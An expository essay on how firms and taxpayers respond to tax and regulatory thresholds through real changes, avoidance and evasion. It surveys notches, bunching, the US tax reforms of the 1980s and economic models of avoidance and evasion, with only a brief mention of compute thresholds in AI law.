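# Real responses, avoidance and evasion: how firms react to tax and regulatory thresholds, and what that implies for AI compute thresholds

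## Thresholds and the three kinds of response to them

In tax law and regulation, a threshold is a value of some measured quantity at which taxes or legal duties begin. The quantity may be a person's income, a company's sales, the floor area of a flat or the number of people on a payroll. People and firms near a threshold have a reason to end up on the side with lower taxes or fewer duties. They can change what they do, which economists call a real response. They can carry on as before but change the date, legal form or name of what they do, which is called avoidance. Or they can misreport it, which is called evasion. Economists who studied the American tax reforms of the 1980s found that people and firms changed dates and labels most and real activity least.

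Laws on artificial intelligence now contain the same kind of threshold, set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

### Why laws draw lines

Thresholds exist because legislators sort cases into a few classes, which creates a line wherever two classes meet. A legislature could in principle treat every case by degrees and have no thresholds, but nobody could administer the resulting system. The economist Joel Slemrod observes in *Buenas notches* (2013) that standard theories of the best possible tax system ignore the cost of running it, and so prescribe a separate rate for every good and service and income taxes that vary with age, height and even genes.

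Size thresholds have a more specific justification. Part of the cost of supervising a firm is fixed, while the revenue it yields, or the harm a rule prevents, tends to grow with the firm. Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax Policy and the Missing Middle*, modelled a government that bears a fixed administrative cost for each firm it taxes. They found that the government may do best to exempt every firm below some level of output, even though some firms will shrink to qualify, leaving few mid-sized firms. Some duties are also hard to impose in part, such as the schedule that American corporations with more than $10 million of assets must file to reconcile the profit in their accounts with their taxable income.

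Exemptions also have drawbacks. Small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt, and the exemption itself draws more of the harmful activity towards them, as Kaplow (2019) notes in *Optimal regulation with exemptions*. Arruñada, in *Thresholds and Exceptions as Regulatory Failures*, doubts that the cost of compliance explains most thresholds, since firms can often contract for compliance and being small need not be much of a handicap. In this account, exemptions reliably reduce opposition to a rule, because exempt firms lose interest in fighting it and may even welcome it if it binds only their competitors. Both accounts could be true of the same threshold, but why the threshold exists matters less to a firm just above it than the cost of being there.

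### Notches, kinks and the dominated region

That cost depends on what changes at the threshold. At a notch, the total burden jumps, so crossing by even one unit costs a lump sum. At a kink, only the rate on further units changes. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes a kink as a break in the slope of the choice set and a notch as a break in its level.

Suppose a tax takes 10% of income from anyone who earns up to 10, and 40% of the *whole* income from anyone who earns more. Someone who earns 10 keeps 9, but someone who earns 11 keeps only 6.6. This drop in after-tax income at the threshold is called a notch. If the 40% rate applied only to income above 10, the threshold would be a kink instead, and the person who earns 11 would keep 9.6.

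| Income before tax | Kept under the notch | Kept under the kink |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 11 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 13 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 12.6 |

American income tax brackets are kinks, though many people mistake them for notches. Slemrod estimates that at least half of the undergraduates who begin a public finance course make this mistake, and that about a quarter of those who finish it still do.

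Under the notch, an earner is better off than at 10 only once income passes 15. Between 10 and 15 lies the dominated region: a range in which the earner could have at least as much money, and more free time, by cutting income back to 10. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, give a general formula for its width. Let *z* be the threshold, *t* the tax rate below it, *d* the rise in the rate on the whole income, and *F* any fixed sum that falls due on crossing. The region ends at the income that leaves the earner with exactly what the threshold income leaves, which makes its width

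(*F* + *d* × *z*) / (1 − *t* − *d*).

In the example *F* is zero, so the width is 0.3 × 10 / 0.6, or 5. A flat fee of 3 for crossing, with the rate left at 10%, would also create a dominated region, about 3.3 wide. Many regulatory thresholds are more like the flat fee, because crossing them mainly adds a fixed set of duties.

People who would otherwise have earned a little more than 10 should therefore settle at 10. The result is bunching, an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold, with a hole in the distribution on the other side. The hole should reach past 15, because someone who earns 16 keeps only 0.6 more than someone who earns 10, and many people would not do the extra work for that. How far it extends depends on how readily people trade income against effort. But even people whose effort does not respond to tax rates have a reason to leave the dominated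 region, which is why a notch can produce bunching where a kink would produce none.

*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) describes how actual data differ from the simple theory. The excess spreads out around a kink instead of forming a single spike, and some people sit in the dominated region above a notch, where the theory predicts nobody. Kleven and Waseem measured how many people stay there, using the records of all personal income tax filers in Pakistan for 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket applied its own rate to a person's whole income, so every bracket boundary was a notch. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of incomes away from the notches to estimate how many people would have been in each range without them, then compared that estimate with the actual number. About 90% of the wage earners expected in the dominated regions were still there,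 as were between 50% and 80% of the self-employed.

Economists call the obstacles to responding frictions. Changing one's hours or job takes trouble, and some people do not know where the threshold is. Pakistanis who had filed a return before were less likely to be in the dominated region. If nine in ten people fail to respond, bunching is about a tenth of what it would be without frictions, so a small amount of bunching below a threshold is weak evidence that the threshold costs little. Pakistan also allows a direct comparison of notches and kinks, because a 2008 reform gave wage earners the choice of an alternative schedule with kinks. Where a notch disappeared, so did the bunching, and Kleven and Waseem found no bunching at the new kinks that they could distinguish from chance.

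### What a threshold can measure

Slemrod divides notches by what the law measures. A *quantity notch* depends on an amount, such as income or floor area. The US Saver's Credit, a subsidy for retirement saving, gave a married couple with an income of $30,000 a tax credit of 50% on up to $2,000 of deposits. A couple with $30,001 received 20%, so the last dollar of income could cost them $600. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the yearly property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 shekels for larger ones, with the higher rate applied to the entire area. A flat just over 120 square metres was therefore taxed about 1,682 shekels a year more than one of exactly 120.

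A *characteristic notch* depends on what sort of thing, place, moment or person the law is dealing with.

- **What:** Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and manufacturers came up with a three-wheeled motorcycle whose long rear benches seated up to eight passengers.
- **Where:** drinkers in Massachusetts, which taxes alcohol heavily, can shop across the border in New Hampshire, which does not.
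- **When:** a sale on 31 December can fall under a different tax rate from the same sale a day later.
- **Who:** many countries let firms with sales below a set figure stay out of value-added tax, and in Japan, where small firms could choose a more favourable version of the tax, firm sizes bunched just under the limit.

Slemrod heard that some people in Jerusalem bought two adjacent flats of less than 120 square metres each and knocked down the wall between them, which gave them the large home they wanted but left it taxed as two small ones. The Indonesian manufacturers instead built a vehicle that would hardly have existed without the tax. Both responses end up on the lower-tax side of a threshold, so counting the flats or vehicles on each side would not distinguish them.

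### Real response, avoidance and evasion

The standard definitions come from Slemrod and Yitzhaki (1999), in *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration*. A real response is a change in the underlying activity. Taxes alter relative prices, and people respond by choosing a different mix of goods and leisure, such as working less or living in a smaller flat. Avoidance legally lowers the tax bill without changing that mix. In their examples, a business can reorganise from a C corporation, which pays corporation tax, into an S corporation, whose profits are taxable only to its owners. A household can relabel a consumer loan as a home equity loan, whose interest may be deductible when consumer loan interest is not. An investor can move a sale into another tax year. Paying an accountant to find deductions for things one has already done also counts as avoidance.

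Evasion, unlike real responses and avoidance, is illegal. Slemrod and Yitzhaki base this distinction on Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916). Holmes wrote that a case falls on one side of a legal line or the other, that a party on the safe side is none the worse for having used everything the law permits, and that evasion means being on the wrong side. Slemrod and Yitzhaki's quotation leaves out his next few words, which describe the line as the one "indicated by the policy if not by the mere letter of the law". Under that description, a scheme that follows the wording of a statute but defeats its purpose could still count as evasion.

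The case shows that lawful avoidance can still fail to prevent a tax. George Bullen, who lived in Wisconsin, had placed nearly a million dollars of securities in a Chicago trust. He could revoke the trust at any time and drew all of its income until he died. His heirs argued that Wisconsin could not tax the fund as an inheritance. Holmes expressly declined to call the arrangement evasion, but he upheld the tax because Bullen's control over the money had been as good as ownership.

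Other writers distinguish avoidance from evasion by whether the taxpayer is open about the facts, not by whether the conduct is legal. Slemrod and Yitzhaki cite the economist John Kay, who defines evasion as concealing or misrepresenting a transaction, and avoidance as admitting the facts but arranging them so that the tax treatment differs from the one lawmakers intended. The two tests agree in most cases. Legality is the more common criterion, and here "evasion" means illegal misreporting or concealment. A fourth term, "reporting response", means any change in what someone declares without a matching change in the activity, whether legal or illegal. It is useful when nobody can tell whether a law was broken.

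These terms all apply outside tax too. Suppose a country imposes extra duties, such as a works council and additional accounts, on firms with 50 or more employees. A firm with 52 employees wants to be at 49 or below.

| Response | What the firm does | People doing its work | Employees it declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real response | Takes on less work and does not replace three people who leave | 49 | 49 |
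| Avoidance | Lawfully re-engages three employees as outside contractors | 52 | 49 |
| Evasion | Keeps all 52 and leaves three off its return | 52 | 49 |

An official who sees only the declarations sees 49 employees in all three cases. The cluster of firms at 49 employees in French data could therefore reflect any mixture of real responses, avoidance and evasion. The mixture matters to employees because a real response eliminates three jobs, while the other two eliminate none. The firm could also get well below the threshold by splitting into two companies of 26 with the same owner and premises.

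The row for avoidance is the least certain. American tax law uses a twenty-factor test to separate employees from contractors, and Slemrod remarks that many of the factors are difficult or impossible to measure. If the three contractors keep their old hours and their old supervisor, an inspector may conclude that they were employees all along and that the firm's declaration was false. If they now work only three days a week for the firm, part of the change is real. Slemrod and Yitzhaki warn that the law may be unclear, or that it may be clear but unknown to the taxpayer or ignored in practice by the authorities. They write that fine distinction among the types of response "is not possible" and that, for many issues, it is not crucial.

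A second source of information sometimes makes a coarser distinction possible. Pakistani employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority. This is third-party reporting, in which someone other than the regulated party supplies the information. Income that an employer has already reported is hard to hide, so Kleven and Waseem compared the bunching in wage earners' declared taxable income with the bunching in the wages their employers reported. They concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. That estimate may be too high. An employer's report is a good check on a worker who understates a salary, but the two can agree to change the reported wage without changing the work, by delaying a bonus a month or calling part of the salary something else.

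## The tax reforms of the 1980s and the ranking they suggested

The United States overhauled its income tax twice in the 1980s, which let economists compare how strongly different kinds of behaviour react to tax. The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 cut the top personal income tax rate from 70% to 50% and lowered the other rates by about 23% in three annual steps. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top personal rate to 28% by 1988 and the main corporate rate from 46% to 34%.

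The 1986 Act also ended many exemptions and deductions to keep total revenue roughly constant. One of them applied to long-term capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares after holding them for at least six months. Until 1987, sellers could exclude 60% of these gains from taxable income, so the top rate on them was effectively 20%. Without the exclusion, the top rate rose to 28%.

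### What the ranking orders

"Supply-side" economists had expected lower tax rates to bring much more work, saving and investment. Slemrod (1992), in *Do Taxes Matter?*, concluded that the economy had responded far less than they hoped. Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, reported, citing his own papers of 1990 and 1992, that the tax changes of the 1980s had affected labour supply, saving and investment much less than they had affected the timing of taxable transactions, the shifting of income from one tax to another, and other financial or "renaming" responses. He called this "a clear hierarchy" and put timing at the top.

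Slemrod's hierarchy ranks responses by how strongly they react to tax. The terms real response, avoidance and evasion instead classify them by whether the underlying activity changes and whether anyone breaks the law. Changing a date or a label is usually avoidance, so avoidance fills the upper part of the ranking and real responses come at the bottom. The terminology has varied, however. *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity* (Kopczuk, 2025) describes a 1995 version in which Slemrod treated retiming as a separate tier from avoidance.

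Evasion has no fixed place in the ranking. Slemrod discusses it separately and warns that most studies of how people respond to tax rely on what taxpayers report to the authorities. An apparent change in work or charitable giving may therefore be partly a change in how honestly people report it.

### Selling before the rate went up

Congress passed the 1986 Act at the end of September, and the higher rate on capital gains took effect on 1 January 1987, so investors had three months to sell at the old rate. Someone in the top bracket with a gain of $100,000 would owe $20,000 by selling in December and $28,000 by selling in January.

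Long-term gains on individual tax returns rose from $139.7 billion in 1985 to $335.9 billion in 1986, then fell to $167.3 billion in 1987 (Longton, Sailer and Wilson, *How Sales of Capital Assets Were Affected by the Tax Reform Act*). According to Slemrod and Yitzhaki, total gains in 1986 were twice those of any earlier year or any of the next several years. The surge was sharpest just before the deadline. *Measuring Permanent Responses to Capital Gains Tax Changes in Panel Data* (Burman and Randolph, 1994) reports that gains on company stock in December 1986 were nearly seven times those of December 1985.

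Longton and her colleagues at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also followed the same taxpayers from year to year. About 7.6 million of them sold assets in 1986, almost exactly as many as in 1985, but 3.1 million of the 1986 sellers had sold nothing the year before. The number of sales still grew after the rate rose, from 36.6 million in 1986 to 40.2 million in 1987. Total gains fell because the assets sold in 1987 had cost their owners far more than those sold in 1986, while the total sale price barely rose. This fits the idea that investors had hurried to sell their most profitable holdings in 1986, although the stock market crash of October 1987 must also have reduced gains.

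Tax also affects the timing of other events. Investors realise unusually large capital losses every December, in time to offset that year's income. Slemrod reports that tax affects when people marry and have children, and that changes in the estate tax even have a small effect on when people die. He adds that some of the effect on deaths may come from misreported dates.

Stock options are another prominent example. An option gives an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a price fixed in advance. With the most common kind, executives owe income tax on the profit in the year they use the option, and they can often choose that year. In 1993 the top personal tax rate rose from 31% to 39.6%. Austan Goolsbee's *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (1997) examined the pay of several thousand executives from 1991 to 1995. Their taxable income fell significantly after the increase, but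 almost all of the fall was a short-run effect of taking income early. Executives without options were about one-sixth as responsive, according to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business.

Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, disputed how much of this was due to tax. They reproduced Goolsbee's result with their own data on chief executives, whose option profits in 1992 were more than double those of 1991. But they found no similar shift around the reforms of 1981 and 1986. Around the 1986 Act, option profits peaked in 1987, even though an executive who waited until 1988 would have paid a rate about 10 percentage points lower. Each peak followed a strong year for share prices, including a 46.6% rise before 1992. Once they allowed for share prices and past option grants, the effect of the 1993 tax increase disappeared.

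They noted that delaying may be harder than hurrying, since some options expire, and that options were a small part of pay in the early 1980s. In *Taxes, High-Income Executives, and the Perils of Revenue Estimation*, Goolsbee later found that executives with options still seemed much more sensitive to the timing of tax changes after he allowed for the stock market. The capital gains of 1986 are better evidence for the ranking, because a rising market alone would not explain a sevenfold jump in the last month before a tax increase.

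### Temporary and permanent responses

A rush to sell before a deadline does not show how much people would sell if the higher rate had always applied. Before the 1990s, economists' estimates of how capital gains respond to tax conflicted. Studies comparing individuals within a single year usually found a strong response, while studies of national totals over many years found a weak one.

Burman and Randolph explained the conflict by the way income varies from year to year. Suppose a business owner has one bad year, drops into a low tax bracket, and sells shares then instead of the year after to pay less tax. A researcher who looked only at that year would see a low tax rate alongside large gains and could conclude that low rates make people sell more, though the owner might sell no more than anyone else over ten years.

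To separate the two effects, they used panel data, which follow the same people over time, in this case through their tax returns for 1979 to 1983. Their model related a person's gains to three things:

- the person's usual tax rate;
- the difference between this year's rate and the usual one;
- last year's rate, because someone who faced a high rate last year may have postponed sales and have more gains left to take.

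Nobody can observe a person's usual tax rate directly, so Burman and Randolph estimated its effect from the highest combined federal and state rate in each person's home state. This rate differs between states but does not change with a person's income, so it captures lasting differences in tax. For the temporary effect, they used the rate each person would have paid on a first dollar of gains rather than the last, because a large sale can itself push the seller into a higher bracket. They also allowed for nationwide conditions in each year.

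Economists express the results as elasticities, which give the percentage change in gains for each 1% change in the tax rate. Tax Notes' *JCT, CBO Find Passthrough Capital Gains Are Sensitive to Tax Changes* reports that Burman and Randolph's elasticity was −0.18 for permanent changes and −6.42 for temporary ones, but describes the estimates as very imprecise. A permanent rise from 20% to 22%, a 10% increase in the rate, would thus reduce gains by about 1.8%.

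Later estimates of the permanent response are mostly larger. *The Sensitivity of the Tax Elasticity of Capital Gains* cites several between −0.66 and −0.8, along with some lower ones. The permanent response is also limited, because investors cannot go on realising more gains than their assets produce. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2019) cites a study that used this limit to put the permanent elasticity at no more than 0.5 in size. Even the largest of these figures is about an eighth of Burman and Randolph's temporary response. Slemrod and Yitzhaki report that William Randolph applied similar methods to charitable donations and again found that the change in timing outweighed the permanent change.

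### New labels for old income

The cut in the top personal rate from 50% to 28% also changed which legal form was best for a business. The owners of an S corporation pay only personal income tax on its profits, whereas a C corporation pays corporation tax and its shareholders pay tax again when they take the money out. In 1986, $1,000 of profit left $540 after tax inside a C corporation, or $500 for an S corporation owner in the top bracket. By 1988, the C corporation kept $660 and the S corporation owner $720. The top personal rate was below the corporate rate for the first time since the federal income tax began.

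Slemrod (1996), in *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s*, reported 375,000 filings for S status in the first half of 1987, compared with about 150,000 per half-year from 1983 to 1986. S corporations filed 22% of all corporate tax returns in 1985 and 42% in 1990. The number of C corporation returns, which had grown by an average of 3.5% a year for two decades, fell by more than 450,000 between 1986 and 1990.

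Some of the new S corporations were new businesses, but most, measured by assets, were existing firms that had changed their tax status. In 1989, firms that had chosen S status more than a year after they were founded held about 69% of the assets of new S corporations. These firms were mostly small, and S corporations still held only a little over 4% of corporate assets. Firms also had reasons to convert besides the tax rates, because the 1986 Act made C corporations less attractive in other ways, such as by expanding a minimum tax on them.

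Households relabelled their debts. The Act ended the deduction for interest on consumer loans but kept it for mortgages and home equity loans. Slemrod and Yitzhaki cite two studies that found a large shift from consumer interest to deductible interest.

Income could also move from the corporate tax to the personal tax without any change in a firm's legal form. Don Fullerton, in a comment published with Slemrod's 1996 paper, gave the example of doctors and executives who owned the companies that employed them. When the corporate rate was below the personal rate, they had paid themselves artificially low salaries and left the rest of their earnings in the company. After 1986 they could raise their salaries instead. Gordon and Slemrod (1998), in *Are "Real" Responses to Taxes Simply Income Shifting*, found that substantial income had shifted from the corporate to the personal tax since 1965,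 as the gap between the two rates generally narrowed.

Relabelling sometimes needs a real change to support it. For many years neither Puerto Rico nor the United States effectively taxed the income of American companies' Puerto Rican affiliates, so the parent companies had a reason to report profits there, but to do so they needed an affiliate with some business of its own. Slemrod and a co-author estimated that the chance to shift income was the main reason for American investment in Puerto Rico, which suggests that this real response served mainly to change where profits were reported.

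### More work, or more reported income?

Between 1978 and 1990, the real income reported on the top 1% of American tax returns grew by 91.6%, compared with 18.9% for everyone else. One early explanation was that people earned more because they could keep more of what they earned. Lawrence Lindsey attributed much of the growth after 1981 to that year's tax cut, arguing that it had reduced the penalty for earning taxable income. Lindsey (1988), in *Did ERTA Raise the Share of Taxes Paid by Upper-Income Taxpayers?*, also stressed that wages, salaries and professional fees made up a growing share of income at the top, which would be expected if people there were working more.

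Martin Feldstein found an even stronger result in *The Effect of Marginal Tax Rates on Taxable Income* (1993). He compared the returns of the same taxpayers before and after the 1986 Act. Among couples who had been in the top brackets, taxable income other than capital gains grew by 71.6% between 1985 and 1988, after an adjustment for general income growth. Feldstein concluded that taxable income was so sensitive to tax rates that raising the top rate would bring in little or no extra revenue.

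Slemrod's 1996 paper shows that the 71.6% depended heavily on a few taxpayers. The top group contained only 57 observations, and nearly three-quarters of its growth came from partnerships and S corporations. A single taxpayer, whose S corporation income rose from about $5,000 to more than $3 million, accounted for 47.5% of that part of the growth, and four taxpayers accounted for 87%. The taxpayer with the $3 million might have had a very successful small business or part-owned a large C corporation that converted to an S corporation.

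Larger samples also showed rapid growth in business income. Gerald Auten and Robert Carroll followed 4,387 taxpayers who were in the top brackets in 1985. By 1989 the group's real income from S corporations had risen 161.8% and its partnership income 351.4%, but its wages and salaries had risen only 4.9%. These figures probably understate growth a little, since people whose incomes are unusually high in one year tend to earn less later.

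Wages mattered more when Slemrod compared the top 0.5% of taxpayers in 1984 with the top 0.5% in 1990, who were partly different people. The group's reported income had grown by $137.5 billion in 1990 dollars, and three sources made up about three-quarters of the increase. Each could have grown for reasons other than extra work.

| Source of income | Increase, 1984 to 1990 | Explanations other than extra work |
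|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $57.0 billion | Fewer retired people in the group; higher pay for the same work; salaries in place of fringe benefits or profits left in a company |
| S corporations | $27.2 billion | Conversion of existing C corporations |
| Partnerships | $21.3 billion | New limits on deducting losses from businesses that the taxpayer does not help to run |

Slemrod concluded that much of the increase after 1986 was income shifting rather than new income. He could not fully account for the increase in wages, and some of it may have been extra work. Nada Eissa found that married women whose tax rates fell sharply increased their work relative to other married women. But their earnings were a small part of top incomes, and married women respond more than any other group in studies of labour supply.

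### Few reforms, one country and rising inequality

Top incomes were also growing for reasons unrelated to tax. American inequality began to increase around 1970, and economists have mostly attributed this to new technology and global trade, which raised the rewards for skilled work. Slemrod tried to separate these causes from the effect of tax, using data from 1954 to 1990 on the share of all wages that went to the top 0.5%. He used the gap in weekly pay between men near the top and bottom of the general wage distribution as a proxy for the non-tax causes.

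Slemrod's estimate of how much lower tax rates had raised the top group's share of wages depended on which years he included. Between 1973 and 1985 that share rose by 1.3 percentage points, of which he could link 0.53 points to the wider pay gap and 0.26 to lower tax rates. When he added the years to 1990, tax rates appeared to explain almost the whole increase. Fullerton argued that this result overstated the effect of tax rates, because people were also responding to changes the 1986 Act had made to the structure of the tax system at the same time. Slemrod agreed that the structural changes had affected the estimate. He also could not rule out that pay at the very top had kept growing for non-tax reasons after the general pay gap stopped widening.

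Later events weakened the case for a large effect of tax rates on income. The top rate rose in 1990 and again in 1993, and after studying those increases, economists lowered their estimates of how much taxable income responds. Inequality surged again in the mid-1990s without any tax change that could explain it. Goolsbee (1999) looked at tax changes over six decades, during which inequality had often followed a different course, but the records from before the 1980s are much less detailed.

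The evidence for Slemrod's ranking comes mainly from one country and a handful of reforms, some of whose features may not recur. The top personal rate fell below the corporate rate only once in the period he studied, and few countries let businesses choose between C and S status, as the United States does. The comparisons also cover only a few years on either side of each reform, which is long enough to see a sale move from January to December but perhaps not to see a change in careers or saving habits. Kopczuk thinks the biggest weakness of empirical work in this area is its failure to account properly for income shifting between taxes.

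Slemrod gave two possible reasons for the small changes in work and saving. People may be unwilling to change how much they work or save, or the tax system may offer them so many other ways to pay less that they don't need to. If a wealthy couple can easily arrange their affairs to avoid the estate tax, for example, they have little reason to save less because of it. If the second reason is right, closing off the easy forms of avoidance could make real responses larger than they were in the 1980s.

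## Why the cheapest response comes first

Every way of escaping a tax or a duty has a cost. A smaller flat is less pleasant to live in, a new legal form requires a lawyer, and a false return may lead to a fine. Slemrod and Yitzhaki put these costs into a single framework, in which people weigh the cost of each response against the tax it saves. In this framework, the ranking from the 1980s largely reflects how costly each response is. Moving a sale from January to December costs an investor very little, whereas working or saving more means giving up leisure or spending.

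### How much avoidance is worth its cost

Take a person who earns *w* an hour and works *L* hours, so that true income is *wL*. A flat tax takes a share *t* of reported income. The person can legally keep an amount *A* out of the tax base, at a cost *C*(*A*) in fees, time and trouble. The money left to spend is

*wL* − *t*(*wL* − *A*) − *C*(*A*).

Each further dollar of avoidance saves *t* in tax but has a marginal cost, *C*′(*A*). This cost normally rises as avoidance increases, because people use the easiest methods first. Further avoidance is therefore worthwhile until its marginal cost equals the tax rate, *C*′(*A*) = *t*.

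Suppose it costs $20 to shelter the first $1,000 of income, $40 for the second, $60 for the third, and so on. At a tax rate of 50%, each sheltered $1,000 saves $500, so a high earner would shelter $25,000. At 28%, the same person would shelter only $14,000.

In this simple version, avoidance barely affects the decision to work. The cost of sheltering does not depend on earnings, so an extra hour brings in *w*(1 − *t*) after tax, the same as without avoidance. The only difference is that the tax saved makes the person somewhat richer.

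In a 1991 model by the economist Joram Mayshar, avoiding tax takes time that could be spent working. The tax a person owes depends on their output, the hours they spend sheltering it and the tax authority's enforcement policy. A consultant who earns $50 an hour after tax will spend time on tax planning as long as each additional hour saves at least $50. If stricter enforcement reduces that saving to $40, the consultant is better off returning to paid work.

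### When higher earnings make avoidance cheaper

*A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation* (Slemrod, 1998) lets the cost of avoidance depend on true income, *wL*, as well as on the amount of avoidance, *A*, so *C*(*A*) becomes *C*(*wL*, *A*). The same amount of avoidance usually costs less as income rises. For example, a $5,000 claim for work expenses may look suspicious from someone who earns $20,000 but ordinary from someone who earns $200,000.

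Let *C*₁ be the change in the cost of avoidance when true income rises by a dollar. At wage *w* and tax rate *t*, an extra hour of work is worth *w*(1 − *t* − *C*₁). *C*₁ is normally negative, so it raises the reward for working, which Slemrod calls the avoidance-facilitating effect. If the tax rate is 40% and *C*₁ is −0.1, someone who earns another $100 pays $40 more tax but spends $10 less on existing avoidance, so the effective tax rate on the extra work is 30%.

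In an extreme case, the cost of avoidance depends only on reported income. Someone who earns another $100 can then keep reporting the same income at the same cost, so the extra $100 is untaxed. In algebraic terms, the person already avoids tax up to the point where sheltering one more dollar costs *t*. Earning another dollar without sheltering it raises reported income by a dollar, which lowers the cost of avoidance by *t*. So *C*₁ equals −*t*, and an extra hour of work is worth the full wage *w*, whatever the person's taste for work or leisure. The tax may still affect hours by making the person poorer.

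The model also predicts that people will react differently to a pay cut and to a tax rise that takes the same amount from each hour's pay. Both make work less rewarding, but only the tax rise gives people a new reason to avoid tax. Slemrod and Yitzhaki point out that even workers who understand their tax rates perfectly could behave this way, whereas Harvey Rosen suggested in 1976 that any such difference would mean workers misperceive their tax rates.

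### Evasion as a gamble

The standard model of evasion comes from a 1972 paper by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo. A person with a fixed true income chooses how much of it to report. With probability *p* the authority detects the hidden income, collects the tax due on it and adds a fine of *θ* for each hidden dollar. Compared with honest reporting, hiding a dollar gains *t* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *θ* with probability *p*, so the expected gain is

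(1 − *p*)*t* − *pθ*.

If the expected gain from hiding income is positive, even a cautious person will hide some. They stop when the added risk outweighs the expected gain, so people who dislike risk more hide less.

Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that many countries set the fine as a proportion of the *tax* evaded, whereas Allingham and Sandmo had made it proportional to the hidden income. With Yitzhaki's correction, the loss from detection is *θt* and the expected gain becomes

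(1 − *p*)*t* − *pθt*.

The tax rate now multiplies both the gain and the loss from evasion, so raising it leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose the fine is half of the evaded tax. At a tax rate of 30%, someone who hides $100 gains $30 if they aren't caught and loses $15 if they are. At 60%, they gain $60 or lose $30. But a higher rate also makes people poorer, and economists usually assume that poorer people are less willing to risk a given sum. Under that assumption, raising the tax rate reduces the income that people hide.

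Studies of American audit data conflict on this prediction. Charles Clotfelter found in 1983 that underreporting rose strongly with the tax rate. Jonathan Feinstein's 1991 study suggested the opposite. Within a single year, a person's tax rate depends mostly on income, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Feinstein's result deserves more weight because he combined data from two years with different tax schedules, which reduces this problem.

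A larger problem with the model is that it predicts far more evasion than occurs, if people are as cautious about tax as they are in other matters. Slemrod and Yitzhaki report that about 1.5% of American returns are audited and that the usual civil penalty is about 20%. At those rates, someone who evades $100 of tax can expect to gain about $98.

Part of the explanation is that *p* varies. It is high for wages that an employer has already reported and low for cash from a second job. It also tends to rise with the amount hidden, so hiding another dollar makes it more likely that the rest will be found. The marginal cost of evasion therefore rises, as it does for avoidance, and even someone indifferent to risk may hide only part of their income. Mayshar shows how to include the dislike of risk too, by treating it as equivalent to a sure payment that would be equally unwelcome. This puts evasion,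 avoidance and real responses on the same scale.

### A firm just above a notch

At a notch, the saving from getting below the threshold is a lump sum, so a firm compares the total cost of each way of getting there. The following example is invented and its numbers come from no study. The threshold is a size of 100, and being above it costs a firm 15. The firm has four options:

- It can shrink to 100, which costs 0.8 for each unit of size it gives up.
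- It can lawfully relabel some of its activity so that it no longer counts, for a flat cost of 5.
- It can misreport its size, which costs 1 to arrange and carries a 10% chance of having to pay 45, made up of the 15 it owed and a fine of 30.
- It can stay above the threshold and pay the 15.

If the firm cares only about expected cost, misreporting costs 1 + 0.1 × 45, or 5.5. If the chance of an audit rises from 10% to 50%, it costs 23.5.

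| Cost of each response | True size 104 | True size 110 | True size 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 100 | 3.2 | 8 | 24 |
| Relabel | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misreport, 10% audit risk | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Misreport, 50% audit risk | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Stay above and comply | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A firm of size 110 relabels because relabelling costs 5, less than any other response. If a regulator closes off relabelling but leaves audits unchanged, the firm misreports, switching from legal avoidance to illegal evasion. It shrinks only if the audit risk also rises to 50%.

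A firm of size 104 shrinks from the start because giving up four units costs only 3.2. This is a real response, even though the firm could relabel instead. A firm of size 130 also relabels if it can, and misreports if it cannot. If it cannot relabel and the audit risk is 50%, it complies, because shrinking by 30 units would cost more than the duties do. The same strict enforcement therefore shrinks a firm of size 110 but not one of size 130.

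The order of responses depends on these costs. If the audit risk were 8% instead of 10%, misreporting would cost 4.6 and the firm of size 110 would choose it over relabelling, unless its owners objected to breaking the law. Firms turn to avoidance first only where it is cheap and the risk or shame of evasion is large enough.

The flat cost of relabelling is the least realistic part of the example, since it implies that even a firm of size 1,000 could get below the threshold for 5. A large firm would normally have more to relabel, and a false claim to be small would be easier to notice. Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, modelled a tax notch at which the cost of concealment grows with the firm. Besides the tax, firms above the threshold bear a fixed cost of compliance. Under their main assumptions, firms sort themselves by size:

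1. Firms just above the threshold shrink to get below it.
2. Somewhat larger firms keep their full income but hide from the authority or falsely claim to be below the threshold.
3. Larger firms still admit to being above it but declare only part of their income.
4. The largest firms comply fully.

Shrinking is cheap only for firms close to the threshold. Hiding costs a fixed share of income, so the biggest firms find it unattractive. If the government raises the threshold slightly, some firms that were hiding to appear below it shrink instead, because they now have to give up less income to qualify. Tax revenue does not change, because these firms avoid the tax whether they hide or shrink.

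Kanbur and Keen acknowledge that such neat groups depend on their assumptions, and they knew of no evidence that identified every type of response to a single tax. They also left out splitting a firm into several smaller ones. Their model suggests an explanation other than frictions for why so many self-employed Pakistanis declared incomes in the dominated region. Some may have earned more and declared only part of it.

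In Peru, some regulations apply to firms with 20 or more formal employees. *Size Dependent Policies, Informality and Misallocation* (Dabla-Norris, Jaramillo Mayor and colleagues, 2018) describes how firms can adjust by reducing their size, changing the mix of workers they employ, or splitting into units below the threshold. The distributions of firm size and of types of worker both show breaks consistent with these responses.

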